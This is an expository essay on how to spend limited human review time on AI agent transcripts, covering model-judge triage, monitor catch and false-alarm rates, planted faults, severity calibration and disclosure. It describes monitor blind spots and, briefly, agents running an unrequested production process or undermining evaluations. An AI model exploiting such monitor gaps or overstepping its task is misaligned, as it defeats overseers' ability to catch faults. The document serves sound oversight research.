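Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent that handles payments has a 2% chance of having made a $10,000 mistake, and a reviewer has to read its whole 50,000-token trace to be sure of finding it. That takes 2.6 hours, so the reading is worth an average of $1.27 a minute. Another agent, which formats reports, has a 20% chance of having made a $100 mistake that a ten-minute check would reveal. That check is worth $2 a minute, so it comes first even though much less is at stake. But if a search tool can list all the payments and checking them takes 20 minutes, that check is worth $10 a minute and comes first instead.

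Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a similar score for reviewing AI answers. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by its severity and by how easily someone could correct it, then divide by the cost of the review. They tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and by the full score put almost the same number of wrong answers in the queue (about 142 and 144), but the number that a reviewer could correct using the available evidence rose from 43 with risk alone to 102 with the full score.

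The full score also left more severe errors unreviewed, because some of them were hard to correct. That would be a poor tradeoff for someone checking an agent's conduct, who needs to know about serious faults whether or not they are easy to fix.

Park and colleagues point out that doing reviews in order of value per minute is not always optimal when reviews can't be split. With five hours left, a one-hour review worth 3 points ranks above a five-hour review worth 10, but doing the shorter review leaves too little time for the longer one. This problem matters less when the budget is large compared with any single review.

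### A few traces in full or a little of each

Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 1,000 traces of 50,000 tokens each, ten of them faulty. Its reviewers can read about 38 traces in full, or spend six minutes on every trace and read about 1,900 tokens of each. The better choice depends on where the evidence is. The next table illustrates this with invented cases and assumes that reviewers recognize the evidence when they see it.

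| Evidence of the fault | Faults found by reading 38 traces in full | Faults found in six minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, equally likely to be anywhere | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two passages at random places, both needed | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| In three of the ten faulty traces, within the last 1,900 tokens | 0.4 | 3 |

Reading traces in full is better when the reviewer has to combine passages or needs time to understand each task before judging the trace. If understanding the task takes five minutes, a reviewer with six minutes per trace has only one left to look for problems. Skimming is better when the reviewer knows where to look and can learn a lot there in a few minutes, as when the agent's final report contradicts the last test result. But skimming also means looking at 990 sound traces, any of which the reviewer could wrongly flag.

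Estimating how common a problem is requires many traces. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within five percentage points.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the budget on additional runs. Their case study of a customer-service benchmark supports this. They started from tasks that nearly all agents failed and that more capable agents failed more often, had model judges look for grading mistakes, and checked each result by hand. Half of the 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. Without those tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.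 More runs on the original tasks would only have measured the misleading score more precisely.

### A thousand traces and 100 hours

If the team with 1,000 traces picks 38 at random and reads them in full, there is a 68% chance that none of them will be faulty. On average, the sample will contain 0.4 faulty traces.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model judge first reads every trace, catching 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones. At $8 per million tokens, this costs $400. The judge flags eight of the ten faulty traces and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, 58 in all. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on excerpts from each needs 29 hours. If the excerpts contain the evidence and the reviewer recognizes it, the team finds eight faults, about 20 times as many as with random reading, in less than a third of the time.

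About 25 of the 29 hours go to false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues argue that someone looking for rare, serious incidents should accept this, because people can easily dismiss a false alarm but will never see a fault the judge missed.

### What the other 71 hours can buy

The judge has missed two faults among the 942 traces it passed. The team could spend its remaining time on the traces that came closest to being flagged, or on a random sample. The estimate in the first row below assumes that the judge scores each trace and that the scores follow the standard bell-curve model.

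| Use of the 71 hours | Traces read | Further faults found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from the next most suspicious traces | 142 | 1.5 |
| Excerpts from random unflagged traces | 142 | 0.3 |
| Random unflagged traces in full | 27 | 0.06 |

Reading traces in the order the judge ranks them finds the most faults, but with diminishing returns. The first 21 hours yield 0.8 faults on average, and the other 50 yield 0.7. If the judge rates some kind of misconduct as normal, those traces will be near the bottom of the ranking, and only random reading is likely to reveal the problem.

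Reading traces at random reveals very little about rare faults. If the team reads 27 unflagged traces in full and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident only that the judge missed fewer than about 100. The judge's catch rate could still be below 10%. Mohl and colleagues estimate that if human readers notice 80% of faults, they would have to read about 75 transcripts and find none to rule out a fault rate above 5%. Reading that many 50,000-token traces would take almost 200 hours.

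Finding a single missed fault can also change the estimate a lot. Suppose the team reads one in ten of the unflagged traces, so each trace it reads stands for ten. If it finds no faults, it will estimate the judge's catch rate at 8 out of 8, or 100%. If it finds one, it will estimate 8 out of 18, or 44%. No possible result would give the true rate of 80%.

Mohl and colleagues used this kind of weighting in their study and aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They wanted about 100 confirmed faults to measure each catch rate but struggled to find that many. They calculated that finding 100 takes about 1,000 transcripts when 10% are faulty. In the example, where 1% are faulty, it would take about 10,000.

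Random samples work much better for common outcomes than for rare ones. In simulations, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) corrected a model judge's results using human labels on a random 12% of the runs, and its estimates were off by about 0.02 on average. With 4,800 separate calibration labels instead, the average error was 0.077. An error of 0.02 is small for an agent's success rate, but it is twice the fault rate in the example.

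Planting known faults is a cheaper way to measure the catch rate. For $40, a judge can read 100 traces with planted faults, each 50,000 tokens long, which gives its catch rate on those faults to within about eight percentage points. METR (2025) built a collection called MALT partly for this purpose, because it had no reliable labels for testing its own monitors. MALT contains manually reviewed examples of behavior that undermines evaluations, some natural and some prompted, along with runs confirmed to be harmless.

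The team in the example could sensibly spend 21 hours on the next 42 most suspicious traces and 50 hours reading 19 random unflagged traces in full. They would get the catch rate from the planted faults, and read the random traces mainly to find kinds of fault that nobody had told the judge to look for.

### Triage with real signals

Triage based on a poor signal can catch fewer errors than random reading. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which AI answers to financial questions a person should review. When the person could review 20% of the answers, methods that used only the models' outputs caught 7% to 25% of the models' confident errors. Random selection would catch 20%. Methods that used the models' internal states caught 26% to 40%.

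Using disagreement between models to choose what to review worked better in *EviSearch* (2026), a study of systems that fill in tables from clinical-trial papers. The selected cells were 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number at random raised it to 93.0%.

The signal can also improve during the review. In simulations, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested methods that learned where the AI was unreliable and sent more human effort there. The best method's error was 3.4% above that of an ideal allocation, compared with 36.4% for dividing the effort evenly.

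Mohl and colleagues ran the most relevant test on agent transcripts. They had two models look for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks and compared the results with human labels. Each table cell gives the catch rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70%, 16% | 42%, 5% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25%, 3% | 45%, 11% |
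| The agent could succeed by guessing | 93%, 14% | 44%, 6% |
| Tools did not work | 74%, 11% | 17%, 8% |

Neither model was better at everything, so a team can't use a single score to choose one judge for all purposes. Many false alarms occurred because the judge lacked context. For example, a judge might report missing software packages as a broken tool when the benchmark left them out on purpose. Telling the judge about such choices would be an easy way to save reviewers' time.

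The human labels are also imperfect. There were only ten confirmed tool failures, and the reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while they worked. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the verdicts so they don't influence the labels.

Evaluators often check mainly what their judges flag. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* ran its scoring instructions on 100 random runs, spot-checked cases flagged as severe, and rewrote the instructions. This suited its aim of avoiding false alarms in severe cases, but checking flagged cases can't show what a judge has missed.

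### Severity scores and thresholds

The allocation rule needs an estimate of the stakes as well as the chance of a fault. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested how consistently 16 models rate severity. The researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 transcripts. Each model read the whole transcript, knew which type of failure to look for, and scored its severity from 1 to 10. The reference scores came from a more elaborate process in which several models knew what had been inserted.

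The models had different biases. The table shows their scores in two cases. In one, an agent ran a full production process when its task was only to fix a bug and write tests. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, but tokens of that type are public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
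| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a team reviews everything that scores 7 or more, it will review both cases using GPT-5.5's scores and neither using those of the other three judges. Switching judges without changing the threshold could therefore overwhelm the reviewers or leave them with almost nothing to read.

Reviewing a fixed number of the highest-scoring traces avoids part of this problem. Opus and Gemini score the production run too low, but still above the token. Ranking doesn't help with Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, which give both cases the same score. Ranks also don't show how much worse one fault is than another, so a team applying the allocation rule still has to decide what loss each score represents.

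Averaging the scores of different models helped more than running one model repeatedly, because repetition reduces random variation but not bias. Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The gain may be overstated, since Apollo Research used the same data to choose the best combinations and to test them. The three models together cost $0.89 per transcript, while Gemini 3 Flash, the recommended cheap option, cost $0.04.

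All these results measure agreement with other models. The researchers adjusted the reference process until it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but the process may share some biases with the judges.

### Evidence that reviewers can check

Once triage has selected a run, the reviewer still must find the important parts. ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote abstract, describes a method called Automated Information Triage. Experts first specify what the evaluation is meant to show, what counts as success, and which milestones and files matter. Automated scanners and model judges then produce an account of the run and its main decision points, with links to the source. The abstract lists as open questions whether these signals are valid and whether they transfer to other tasks.

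Pilditch and colleagues' Transect tool labels what an agent was doing at each turn and places the labels on a timeline, where reviewers can open the original text. In the 13-million-token evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs, and the timeline marks the rest so that reviewers know which labels to treat with caution.

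Agreement does not show that a label is right. Only two outputs received the label for forming hypotheses, which could mean that the agent hardly formed any or that the judge missed them. Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that something did not happen.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

A statement that reviewers examined 1,000 transcripts could mean anything from a keyword search to thousands of hours of reading. Readers of an evaluation need to know which people and models read the transcripts, how much of the text they read, how they chose the passages, and how often they were wrong.

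According to Redwood Research, OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts for an investigation of a July 2026 security incident involving its agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of the investigators' statement, names the three people who worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR (2026) adds that OpenAI set the range of dates, and that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. Even if the three people had each read for eight hours on all six days, they would have had less than nine minutes per transcript on average. An outsider can therefore tell from these disclosures that models must have done most of the reading.

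For the 1,000-trace example, a useful disclosure might look like this:

| Item | What the team would report |
|---|---|
| Amount read | A model read all 1,000 traces once. People spent 50 hours on excerpts from 100 traces and 50 hours reading 19 in full. |
| Readers | The judge's name, version and instructions; the reviewers' number and expertise; whether they saw the judge's verdicts |
| Selection | The judge flagged 58 traces, the team added the next 42 by score, and it drew 19 at random from the rest. The judge chose the excerpts. |
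| Errors | Catch rate and false-alarm rate for each range of trace lengths, with the number of faulty and sound traces behind each figure |

A single catch rate can hide the effect of length. If a judge catches 95% of faults in short traces and 50% in long ones, and two thirds of the test faults are in short traces, its overall rate is 80%. A team whose own traces are all long would then expect the judge to catch 80% of faults when it would catch only about half. The number of planted faults also matters, because a judge that catches eight of ten could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Planting 100 faults in each of three length ranges would give much more precise estimates, and model reading would cost only about $120 if the traces averaged 50,000 tokens. Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on automated judges as an open question, so publishing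 the results would also help other evaluators.

Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the transcripts, the judges' settings and the stored results, because rerunning the same judge may produce different labels. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs too, with restricted access where they contain private or sensitive material. Other evaluators could then read a different random sample, which would help find rare faults that a single team doesn't have enough hours to find.
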